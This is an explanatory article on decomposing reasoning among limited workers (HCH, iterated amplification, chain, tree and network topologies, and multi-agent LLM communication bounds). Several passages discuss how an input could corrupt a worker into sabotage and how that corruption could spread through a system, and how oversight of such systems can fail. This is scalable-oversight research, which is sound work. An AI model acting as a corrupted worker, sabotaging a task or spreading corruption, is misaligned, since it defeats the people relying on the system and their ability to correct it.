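# Tree, serial and networked topologies for decomposed cognition

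## Dividing reasoning among limited workers, and why their inputs were kept small

Decomposed cognition means solving a large problem with many workers, each of whom sees only a small part of it. A worker can be a person or one running instance of an AI model. The idea developed in AI safety research in the second half of the 2010s, when Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, was looking for a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too large for one person to judge. Ought, a non-profit that tested the idea with human participants, called it factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes breaking sophisticated reasoning into small, mostly independent tasks for people who never see the whole problem. Workers still have to exchange information, and a system's topology is the pattern of who may send information to whom. Topology affects how long the work takes, how much each worker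 must read, and what happens when a worker makes a mistake or deliberately undermines the task.

Suppose a worker has fifteen minutes to explain why a character in a 600-page novel leaves her family. That is too little time to read the book, but the worker can give twenty pages to each of thirty helpers, ask what those pages show about the character's reasons, and write an answer from their short replies. A helper who finds twenty pages too many can divide them again. The answer may be good even though nobody has read the whole novel, but it may miss things that only a reader of the whole book would notice, such as a slow change in the narrator's tone. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a catalogue of ways to combine short pieces of human work, includes a question of this kind among its sample tasks and gives each worker the same fifteen minutes.

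### HCH, amplification and distillation

HCH is the idealised version of helpers who call on helpers. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, defines it through a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered HCH as his most precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, and as an ideal that real systems could only approximate.

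Readers of the post asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, it never ends and nobody does any work. It ends if Hugh answers whatever he can and hands down only questions smaller than the one he received. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might ask for three lemmas, and the copy who receives a lemma either proves it or asks for smaller ones. Christiano conceded that if questions do not shrink in this way, a whole class of answerers satisfies the definition of HCH, and some of them may be bad. Another reader asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. That arrangement has about 1.1 billion workers. Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could also pass on references to material they had not read. The reader was unconvinced,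 since a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

Nobody can hire 1.1 billion copies of one person, so *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses copies of a machine learning model instead. A human expert H receives a question Q and writes a sub-question, which the model X answers. H uses that answer to write another sub-question, and after a fixed number of rounds composes an answer to Q. In this step, called amplification, H and the copies of X form a composite system, written Amplify^H(X), that should do somewhat better than X alone. In the other step, distillation, X is trained to predict the composite system's answer directly, without the sub-questions. Improving X also improves the composite system, and the cycle repeats. X starts out answering at random, so at first H does all the work and X learns to copy the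 answers to the simplest questions. Once X can handle those, H can build on them to answer slightly harder ones. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The three researchers noted that the experiments leave open whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The tree of decompositions only generates training data, and the trained model, X, may reach its answers by an entirely different route.

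The method remains a candidate for supervising systems stronger than their supervisors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists it among the main techniques. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for formal guarantees and impossibility results for this family of techniques.

### How much one worker may read

Discussion of amplification in 2018 conflated two conceptions of the overseer, the person who receives a question, sets the sub-questions and combines the replies. The two differ in bandwidth, the amount of information a worker may read or pass on in one step. A high-bandwidth overseer takes requests in ordinary language and has between fifteen minutes and a day for each, during which she may read as much as she can. It is uncertain whether decomposition would work with such overseers. For example, a group might be unable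 to solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if none of its members knew the subject and each had only fifteen minutes with the book.

A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to the original question and to every reply to a sub-question, though the overseer may pass along a reference to something larger without opening it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries would contain nothing able to corrupt a careful person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know at what size between the two the assumption would become unsafe.

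These large numbers of possible inputs correspond to very short messages. A message of n symbols from an alphabet of a symbols can take aⁿ forms, so a two-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁸ possible forms. The same calculation gives the following approximate lengths for other kinds of input.

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
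| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

The range in the last row is generous because it is based on only about 2.6 bits of information per word of running English. At five bits a word, it would be 5 to 20 words. On either assumption, the safe end of the range is about a sentence, and the helper with twenty pages of a novel has far more text than even the upper end allows.

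A person who can receive only finitely many inputs could be replaced by a lookup table that records her response to each one. At thirty seconds an entry, a table of 10⁸ entries would take about 830,000 hours, or some 400 working years, to compile, which is a large but conceivable project. *Universality and security amplification* accepts that, if the scheme works, a giant lookup table of human responses, consulted often enough, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Anyone who doubts that many consultations of a fixed table could accomplish some task should equally doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. Intuitions about what a large team of intelligent people can do don't apply here, because the workers cannot use most of what makes them intelligent.

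Christiano acknowledged that keeping inputs small could lose some of what people know. He discussed an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, in which a translator who learned French through long exposure cannot state that knowledge as rules and can apply it only by reading whole sentences. If no worker ever sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. A person's sense of what a request means, or of what would count as helping, may be just as hard to spell out in small steps. Christiano replied that the system could learn such things from outside sources, at some risk, provided that enough of these limited workers together could still become arbitrarily capable. He left open whether they could. He gave even odds that, if amplification worked well, it would rest on a core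 of reasoning that researchers understood explicitly rather than a messy one learned from people.

He accepted this drawback because a rich input can corrupt a worker. In his usage, a corrigible worker behaves cooperatively and honestly towards the person it serves, and helps that person notice and correct mistakes. An attack is an input that makes a worker stop behaving this way. For example, a clever argument or a threat might persuade a conscientious person to sabotage the project. The attack could arrive in the original question, or a worker could stumble on it in the middle of a long computation. The corrupted worker still writes sub-questions and replies, so it can pass the same argument to others. Adding workers creates more chances for one to be corrupted, and if the workers have high bandwidth, the corruption could spread from that one to the whole system.

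Workers can lapse at random as well as under attack. Christiano imagined being struck by an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. At that rate, the ten-level tree described above, with its 1.1 billion working days, would contain about 1,100 such days. He thought it was probably possible to combine workers so that scattered lapses do no harm, which he called reliability amplification. An attack is harder to deal with because it works consistently. If ten copies of one person read the same corrupting argument, all ten fail. Christiano used the term security amplification for making a group harder to attack than any one of its members, and he proposed to achieve it by keeping each worker's inputs small. If the group breaks a dangerous message into pieces too simple to be attacks, nobody reads the whole message, although the claim that the pieces are harmless needs its own argument.

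### Chain, tree and network

Workers with these limits can be connected in a chain. To read a novel, the first worker reads the opening twenty pages and writes notes, the next receives those notes with the following twenty pages, and so on to the end. Ought calls this iteration and writes a chain of three as H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where x is the task and H is a short spell of human work. The innermost call happens first, each call receives the previous partial answer, and the number is how many calls remain after it. Everything a later worker knows about earlier work has to fit into notes she can read within her time limit. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described Relay, a web application for running chains with real people, who took turns changing a shared workspace under a strict limit of, for example, ten minutes each.

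In a tree, the person with the question gives out the thirty sections at once and waits. Each helper starts with a fresh context containing only her own sub-question, and replies only to the person who asked it. If she has helpers of her own, they reply to her. Messages therefore travel up and down the branches but never across them. HCH is a tree without a limit on its size, and amplification builds one level of a tree in each round of training. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the more practical example of defending a computer network, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways those attacks might interact. The worker who studies the interactions depends on the other two workers' findings, which in a tree can reach her only through the person who set all three tasks.

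A network removes that restriction. If the helper with chapter four is puzzled by a stranger at the door, she can ask the helper with chapter twelve who he is. This is a lateral message, one between workers neither of whom assigned the other's task. It avoids the detour through a common superior, but it makes each worker's duty less clear. In a tree, as Ought observes, a worker's duty is simply to return whatever is most helpful to the worker who called on her. In a network, her actions can also alter distant parts of the computation without passing through her parent.

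A design can combine trees and chains. For example, when human workers wait for replies to their sub-questions, Ought prefers to have a different person take over the workspace after each wait, which turns each node of the tree into a short chain.

### Four safety properties

A system has *small-input safety* if no worker receives an input complex enough to be an attack, and *containment* if a corrupted worker cannot corrupt the rest. Together these properties were the stated motive for the low-bandwidth overseer, but a system can have either without the other. Suppose page 300 of the novel contains a passage that can turn its reader into a saboteur. Small-input safety requires that no helper ever sees the whole passage, whereas containment allows one helper to read it and be corrupted, as long as nothing she writes afterwards can corrupt anyone else.

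The wider case for decomposition also depends on *independence*, which means that workers do not coordinate, or fail together, against the purpose of the system. Reliability amplification is hard to imagine without it. If three workers each go wrong once in a thousand tasks and their failures are unrelated, a majority vote goes wrong about three times in a million. If all three are copies of one model and fail on the same tasks, the majority goes wrong once in a thousand, which is no better than one worker alone. Christiano's ten copies convinced by one argument are a failure of independence even if they never communicate.

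Work is *checkable* if an inspector can judge it by reading small pieces of it. This property underlies the contrast in Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer between process-based systems, in which people directly supervise steps of reasoning that they can understand, and outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. Distillation limits checkability, since a model that has learned to answer in one go produces no tree of sub-answers to read. Even when the tree survives, the fault may not lie in any single piece. In an example from *Universality and security amplification*, one worker asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values, and the group then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they make the system pursue a description that may be wrong, regardless of whether the user can still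 correct it. Ought raised the same worry about failures that go unnoticed because nobody sees the big picture, and proposed a command that turns the whole tree into data for further workers to examine. Those workers would also see only small portions at a time, and Ought suspected that their task would be hard for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve in small pieces.

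## Counting the cost of a topology in steps, workers and messages

Thirty people can get through a novel sooner than one, but how much sooner depends on how many messages they must exchange to put the answer together. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) define exactly how to count time, workers and messages when the workers are language models. They also prove, for three kinds of task, how far extra workers can shorten the job.

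### Workers as nodes in a graph

In the formal model, the input is N tokens long. A token is the unit of text (a word, part of a word or a single symbol) that a language model reads and writes. Each of w workers starts with a chunk of N/w tokens. At each time step, a worker either writes one token of its own reasoning, which it can consult later, or receives one token from another worker. It can send a token to one other worker or broadcast it to all of them. One worker acts as manager and writes the final answer.

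A graph of the computation has a node for every worker at every step and an arrow wherever a token passes from one node to the next. Its width is the number of workers. Its size is the number of nodes, which measures total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path, a proxy for elapsed time because the steps on a path must happen one after another. The communication budget is the number of nodes that send a message, so a broadcast to a thousand workers counts once and a message of ten tokens counts ten times.

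All the workers are Transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A Transformer uses attention to compare a query with every token in its text at once, so it can look up one entry in a long list in a single step, and only the tokens it writes or receives add to the depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that a machine reading one item at a time would need one step per entry. A human helper with twenty pages of a novel is closer to that machine, so the bounds below do not carry over unchanged to teams of people.

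### Extra workers do not reduce the total work

A single worker can do whatever a team does in the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor. This result is called the conservation of size. In the proof, one worker imitates each member of the team in turn. It writes the member's name, then the token that member would have written, looking back only at tokens that belong to that member. It then moves to the next member that has not finished, and keeps cycling through the team. Only the names add to the total number of tokens, roughly doubling it. The single worker needs a context long enough to hold everything the team read and wrote.

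*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar result for information. Here C is the full context, M is the set of messages that a team computes from it, and Y is the correct answer. Processing cannot add information, so I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A worker that makes the best possible use of the full context will therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages. Real language models use long contexts imperfectly, so a team may do better in practice.

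A team may still finish sooner than a single worker. No worker can take more steps than the longest path contains, so w workers together take at most w times the depth. Depth is therefore at least the size (total steps) divided by the width (number of workers). For example, 32 workers need a depth of at least 32 to complete 1,024 steps of work.

Getting near that minimum requires more than a constant number of messages. Suppose a team can solve a task with a constant number of messages, however long the input and however many workers share it. If each worker gets a single token, it has so little to process that it finishes in a fixed number of steps. A Transformer processes all the positions in its text in parallel, so one Transformer with some extra layers can do the work of all these workers as it reads and mark where one of them would have sent a message. It can then replay those messages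 in a constant number of written steps. One worker could therefore do the task in constant depth, so a team has no time to save.

### Recall, state tracking and k-hop reasoning

In recall, the input is a list of N pairs, such as names and telephone numbers, and every worker knows which name to look for. Each worker searches its own chunk, and the one that finds the name sends the number to the manager. Depth and communication stay constant however long the list is. Adding workers allows the system to search a list too long for any one worker, but it doesn't save time.

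Communication stays constant only if the other workers stay silent when they find nothing and the worker holding the entry knows the query. A worker with a table of K yes-or-no entries that doesn't know which one the reader wants must send on the order of K bits, a classical result that *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) draws on. If the reader asks first, the question takes log₂ K bits and the reply takes one, for a total of 11 bits when the table has 1,024 entries.

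State tracking means working out the combined effect of a sequence of operations, such as the position on a chessboard after a list of moves. The simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Transformer needs a chain of reasoning that grows in proportion to N, the number of bits, to compute parity. By conservation of size, no team can compute it with less total work.

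A team can divide that work, however, because the result does not depend on how the operations are grouped. Suppose four workers split the string 11100100 into 11, 10, 01 and 00. They compute parities of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first worker sends its result to the second, and the third sends its result to the fourth. The second and fourth each combine the result they receive with their own, and both get 1. The second then sends its 1 to the fourth, which combines the two values and returns 0, meaning even. With w workers, this protocol, called prefix sum, has a depth of order N/w + log w and uses about w messages. It cannot use substantially fewer, because flipping any bit changes the answer, so every worker must report.

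The figures below are for a string of 1,024 bits and count one step per bit and one per round of combining. The true figures differ from these by constant factors.

| Workers | Steps on own chunk | Rounds of combining | Depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 8 | 128 | 3 | 131 | 7 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 | 31 |
| 128 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 127 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1,023 |

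With 32 workers, the job takes 37 steps instead of 1,024. Adding 992 more workers saves only another 26 steps and requires 992 more messages. Combining the reports in pairs takes five steps, while a single manager receiving all 31 reports one at a time would need 31.

In k-hop reasoning, the input is a set of N facts about who is related to whom, and answering the question requires combining k of them. "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" has two hops. The manager asks all the workers who George's friend is, the worker with that fact replies, and the manager broadcasts the next question. Depth and communication are both of order k, whatever the number of workers. A ten-hop question takes about twenty steps, one for each broadcast and one for each reply, with either 32 workers or 1,024. With w workers, the total work is of order wk, because every worker searches its chunk at every hop.

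No protocol avoids this in the worst case, where two workers hold alternate links of the chain and must exchange on the order of k bits. A token carries only about log(N + k) bits and each worker can send one token per step, so the depth is at least on the order of k/log(N + k).

| Task | Depth | Communication | Size | Effect of adding workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant | w | Longer inputs, no time saved |
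| State tracking | N/w + log w | w | N | Less time, more messages |
| k-hop reasoning | k | k | wk | Longer inputs, no time saved, k messages needed |

Extra workers save time only in state tracking, but in all three tasks they reduce how much of the input each worker reads. That may justify using them for someone who wants small inputs for safety. But even a 32-bit chunk can take about 4.3 billion forms, well above the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe about. Staying below 10⁸ requires chunks of at most 26 bits, so the 1,024-bit string needs at least 40 workers, even though it would fill less than half a page of print.

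### Tests on Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these predictions on two of Meta's language models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They fixed in advance what each copy of the model would send and to which other copies, and told each copy its role. For comparison, eight copies each read the whole input and voted on the answer. More than eight voters brought no significant improvement.

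In the 2026 version of their paper, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran a needle-in-a-haystack test of recall, hiding a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a collection of essays. They tried 11 text lengths, from 10,000 to 100,000 words, and 11 positions for the sentence, with ten runs of each combination on the 8B model. Workers that read 2,000-word chunks and reported to a manager found the sentence in 99.6% of runs, against 94% for the voters. The voters' accuracy fell unevenly with length, to 73% at 100,000 words. They found the sentence in every run at 64,000 and 73,000 words, but failed every time it was at the very start of the shortest text. In five of the 121 combinations, the voters were wrong in all ten runs. This suggests that the copies were failing together on the same text, which voting cannot fix.

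An earlier test ran the 70B model on lists of key-value pairs. Voters did about as well as workers who split the list, and sometimes better, when it had 64 to 512 pairs, but they fell behind on longer lists. Splitting a short list is risky because a worker whose chunk lacks the entry may invent one.

The parity test used strings of 16 to 512 bits. On the 70B model, a tree in which each worker combined four results was more accurate than either voting or a single manager with many workers, and its advantage grew with string length. The 8B model showed a similar pattern at lower accuracy because it flipped bits by mistake more often. Depth, in tokens, fell as communication rose, as the theory predicts, but rose slightly at the highest levels of communication because workers kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure before answering.

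The k-hop test used questions of 4 to 20 hops over up to 500 facts, with 20 facts per worker. The manager that asked one question at a time generally did better than the voters, and the gap was wider with 500 facts than with 100. Voting sometimes did better at four hops. The researchers explain that the risk of a mistake in each round then outweighs the difficulty of searching a longer list. Token use rose with the number of hops, as expected if depth is of order k.

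These results agree with the theory, but the researchers chose the tasks to match it. They also excluded models trained to reason at length, which do not always follow a prescribed procedure and whose reasoning may not be visible. The tests therefore do not show how much such models would gain from dividing the work in the same way.

### Majority voting and the parity problem

The voters in these tests never exchange messages, which makes parity much harder to compute. Suppose each voter reads all N bits and writes a chain of reasoning of order log N tokens, the depth that prefix sum needs with N workers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that a majority vote can then be right on every string only if the number of voters grows at least as fast as 2 to the power Nᶜ, for some constant c above zero. That is faster than any polynomial in N, whereas prefix sum needs only N workers.

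The proof replaces each voter with a circuit of AND and OR gates. A chain of log N tokens can take a limited number of forms, and for each form a circuit with a fixed number of layers can check whether the voter would have written it. Joining these circuits gives one circuit per voter, and a majority gate on top produces the vote. A 1991 theorem states that circuits of this shape need near-exponential size to compute parity. Each voter's circuit is much smaller than that, so computing parity requires enough voters to bring the total to near-exponential size.

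The theorem covers only error-free voting, though the researchers conjecture that something similar holds for good accuracy. It also concerns growth over very long inputs. The constant c shrinks as the circuit gains layers. With ten layers, Nᶜ is only about 1.2 at N = 1,024, so the bound gives no useful minimum for strings of the length tested.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, found problems on which one long chain of reasoning can match a vote over exponentially many short ones. The problems concern whether points in a graph are connected, and the proof relies on unproven conjectures in complexity theory. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma3 12B at practical lengths, on long sequences of simple steps. Voting over parallel attempts, with the same total number of tokens as one chain of reasoning, did slightly better than the model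 without reasoning but much worse than the chain. On mathematics and common-sense questions, however, voting has been highly competitive.

### What the model leaves out

In the formal model, every worker does its part perfectly. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues treat mistakes in a separate calculation for parity. If each call to a worker goes wrong independently with probability ε, the final answer is wrong whenever an odd number of calls go wrong. This happens with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴹ)/2 after M calls. With 1,024 bits split among 32 workers, there are 32 calls to process the chunks and 31 to combine the results. If each call has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the answer is wrong about 6% of the time. If every call instead combines just two bits, there are 1,023 calls, and at the same error rate the answer is wrong about 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.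 Larger chunks mean fewer calls, but each call is harder and more likely to fail.

Parity also suits the formal model unusually well because one bit captures everything about a chunk that later steps will need, whereas a chapter of a novel has no such summary. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the resulting losses into three kinds, none of which the bounds above include: "task noise" from dividing a task with interdependent parts, "model noise" from a worker's trouble with long text, and "aggregator noise" from combining the answers.

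Chu and Shen give a simple case in which accurate summaries omit the information a manager needs. One worker knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If each reports the probability that the order is correct, both truthfully report 50%, and the manager learns nothing. If they report the connector types instead, the manager can tell whether the order is correct. In a fuller version of this test, combining the workers' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60 for each of three language models, while forwarding the specifications gave 60.

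A complete message does not guarantee a correct answer. When Chu and Shen sent a model a compressed table of 1,024 entries, the model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until they let it reason for longer. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that sorts tasks by how much communication they need, teams of language models actively exchanged information but often failed to combine it into an answer.

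The formal model also includes no corrupted workers. In the parity protocol, one corrupted worker can reverse the answer by reporting the wrong bit. In recall, a corrupted worker can falsely report finding the entry, leaving the manager with two numbers and no way to choose. In k-hop reasoning, a corrupted manager can reach every worker with one broadcast, which adds only one to the communication budget. That budget counts the tokens workers send, not their content or how many workers read them, so corruption may still spread quickly through a topology with a small budget.

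## Serial chains: each worker hands notes to the next

Only one worker in a chain is busy at a time, so the chain's depth equals its size. Adding workers never shortens a job, but it makes longer jobs possible. One person with fifteen minutes can solve only fifteen-minute problems, but a hundred such people working in turn have 25 hours between them, provided each can pick up where the last one stopped.

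Every worker in Ought's iteration scheme receives the whole problem, x, and the partial answer so far, so nobody depends on a predecessor's paraphrase of the problem. Each worker also knows how many calls remain. A worker with two calls left can sketch a plan or try something risky, but the last worker must write the final answer.

A chain imperfectly imitates one person thinking for a long time. Ought considers letting workers edit and delete notes as well as add to them. One person would remember what she had deleted and why, but a successor who sees only the latest version may spend her whole turn on an idea that an earlier worker already abandoned.

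### How long the notes must be

Suppose a novel opens with a ball, and any of the n people in town may have been there. The first worker reads the guest list. A later worker discovers that someone in town stole a letter that night, and has to say whether that person was at the ball. The first worker could not know who the question would be about.

There are 2ⁿ possible guest lists, since each of the n people is either on the list or not. If there are fewer than 2ⁿ possible notes, at least two different lists must produce the same note. Some person is on one of those lists but not the other. If the question is about that person, the later worker sees the same note and the same question in both cases, so she gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. To be right every time, the workers need at least 2ⁿ different notes, so each note needs at least n bits.

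Tolerating some errors lowers this figure only by a constant factor. If the guest list is random and the later worker may be wrong one time in ten, the notes still need about 0.53n bits. Christiano felt fairly safe about a set of 10⁸ inputs, but a note from that set can record attendance for at most 26 people. He thought a set of 10³⁰ inputs was fairly unsafe, and a note from that set can cover at most 99.

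The limit disappears if the first worker knows the question, because she can then answer it in one bit. Every worker in Ought's scheme knows x, so the difficulty comes from questions that arise along the way. For example, a worker reading chapter two doesn't know that an umbrella in the hall will matter in chapter thirty.

A second pass through the book often solves this. The worker who discovers the question writes it in the notes, and a fresh worker rereads the scene at the ball. Because the question is now known, the notes need only hold a name and a one-bit answer instead of the whole guest list. If the answer raises a new question, the chain may need a third pass.

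Extra passes help less when the question concerns the whole list. Suppose the workers must find out whether anybody attended both of two balls. On the first pass, the notes can record which of the first 26 townspeople attended the first ball, and a later worker can check those names against the guests at the second. Each further pass covers the next 26 people, so a town of 1,024 takes 40 passes. The notes need not include which group is due, because workers can tell from the number of calls remaining. A classical theorem shows that two people comparing such lists must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of townspeople, even if they may occasionally be wrong. Halving the length of the notes therefore roughly doubles the number of passes needed.

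### Ten-minute relays

In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, later one of Christiano's co-authors on amplification, proposed a game called relay programming, in which a team gets a hard programming puzzle and each member has ten minutes to work on it. The first player reads the puzzle and writes an email for the second, and new players take over in turn until somebody solves it. Shlegeris imagined a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might name three approaches, the next three might each investigate and summarise one, and a fifth might choose between them. He expected the game to be impossible with ten-second turns and much easier with two-week turns.

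Ought ran the game from September to November 2018 on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require programming. One puzzle asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players shared a document for notes and a code editor, and the website checked their answers. By the end, 103 people had played for a total of 48 hours and solved four problems. An earlier progress update, when there had been 98 players, counted 281 attempts at 40 problems.

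Most of these failures are hard to blame on decomposition. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, and the average problem received only seven turns, or 70 minutes. Some participants could not have solved the problems alone either. Most players were also strangers and could not be sure that the code they inherited was sound. Each had only ten minutes, which is little time to find a fault in a large, unfamiliar program. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem without solving it, probably in part because of a one-line bug that none of them fixed.

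The relays mainly tested how much time players spent catching up, rather than the effect of limiting the notes, since the shared document could be as long as the players liked. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten-minute turn to read. Suppose a problem requires 60 minutes of new work. If reading takes five minutes of each turn, the team needs 12 turns, or two hours. If reading takes nine minutes, the team needs 60 turns, or ten hours, and if it takes all ten, the team never finishes.

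Better notes reduce this overhead. In Ought's experiments, it seemed to help when players restated the problem more simply for the next person, wrote tests for each part, and kept a list of tasks with the good next steps marked. Longer turns and faster readers also help, and a language model can read ten pages in seconds. But a 26-bit note cannot record the attendance of 27 people, however long its reader has. Ought came to prefer limiting bandwidth rather than time, because 90-second turns had made participants frantic in a separate set of experiments. It gave the example of a 400-character cap on what a worker reads or writes. That is tight for a person, but 400 lowercase letters and spaces can carry about 1,900 bits, far more than the 26 bits on the safe side of Christiano's estimate.

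Some ideas may take longer than one turn to absorb, however good the notes are. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined workers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and reach algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them, one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He thought no everyday comparison explains the method well enough to design anything with it, and that people who don't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent such a comparison. The workers might produce the method by following rules they don't understand, like a person executing a computer program by hand, but then their good intentions could not guide the result. Christiano, whose replies appear in the same post, agreed that amplification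 cannot do better than letting one person think for arbitrarily long, and that well-meaning workers can jointly carry out a harmful computation. But he thought that people with short turns would eventually converge on good enough answers. He saw the dispute as being about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to resolve it with experiments on simple tasks. The relays do not resolve it, since their puzzles needed at most an hour or two of work from people who could already program.

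### Small errors over many steps

Each extra call adds a chance of failure. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and any mistake spoils the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about four times in 100,000.

An early experiment on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed both this cost and the benefit of working in steps. EleutherAI, a research group, gave the model arithmetic expressions with brackets inside brackets. At the simplest level, the model got 66% right when it wrote out the intermediate steps and 15% when it answered directly. The figures were 39% and 4% at the next level, and 17% and 2% at the third. A single wrong step often carried through to the final answer. These results are now only of historical interest, because later models make far fewer mistakes per step.

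Voting at each step can stop errors from accumulating if the errors are independent. Suppose three workers attempt every step and the chain continues from the majority's result. If each worker has a 1% error rate, at least two of the three go wrong about three times in 10,000, so a chain of 100 steps succeeds 97% of the time, compared with 37% without voting. Voting only at the end would be worse here than relying on one chain, because if three complete chains each have a 37% chance of being right, at least two of them are right only 30% of the time.

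In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule, in which workers vote on a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds. For p = 0.99, the formula gives these results.

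| Lead required (k) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With k = 4, a step takes about four votes on average, and workers can cast most of them at the same time, so voting adds workers at each step but hardly lengthens the chain. Voting does depend on giving each worker very little to do. A worker who took 1,000 steps at a time would get them all right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never include two correct answers.

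### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). When earlier researchers asked language models to write out whole solutions, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

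In MAKER, each worker makes one move. It receives the position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy, and returns the next move and the new position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place.

All the workers were copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. Meyerson and colleagues required a move to lead by three votes before accepting it. They also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a confused model tended to ramble. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. The chain made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

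*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers an outside explanation, a theory in which checks at every level keep errors near zero even in very deep systems, and treats MAKER as an example. MAKER matches the theory only in structure, though, because the theory covers deterministic checks and MAKER relies on repeated random sampling.

MAKER's workers sometimes made correlated errors. In a preliminary test on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs of the model were never wrong on the same step. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and discarding suspect responses reduced the excess. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. Two of the wrong responses mistook the largest disk, at the bottom of a peg, for the one on top. Both chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes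 for different answers.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases where many copies reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. If this happens at each step with probability π, and the shared error wins the vote, then a chain of s steps succeeds with probability at most (1 − π)ˢ, whatever the value of k. For a million-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, π must be no more than about one in ten million.

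The Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to short notes because the right move depends only on where the disks are and whether the smallest one has just moved. Twenty disks have 3²⁰ legal positions, about 3.5 billion, so 32 bits can record the position and one more bit whether the smallest disk moved last.

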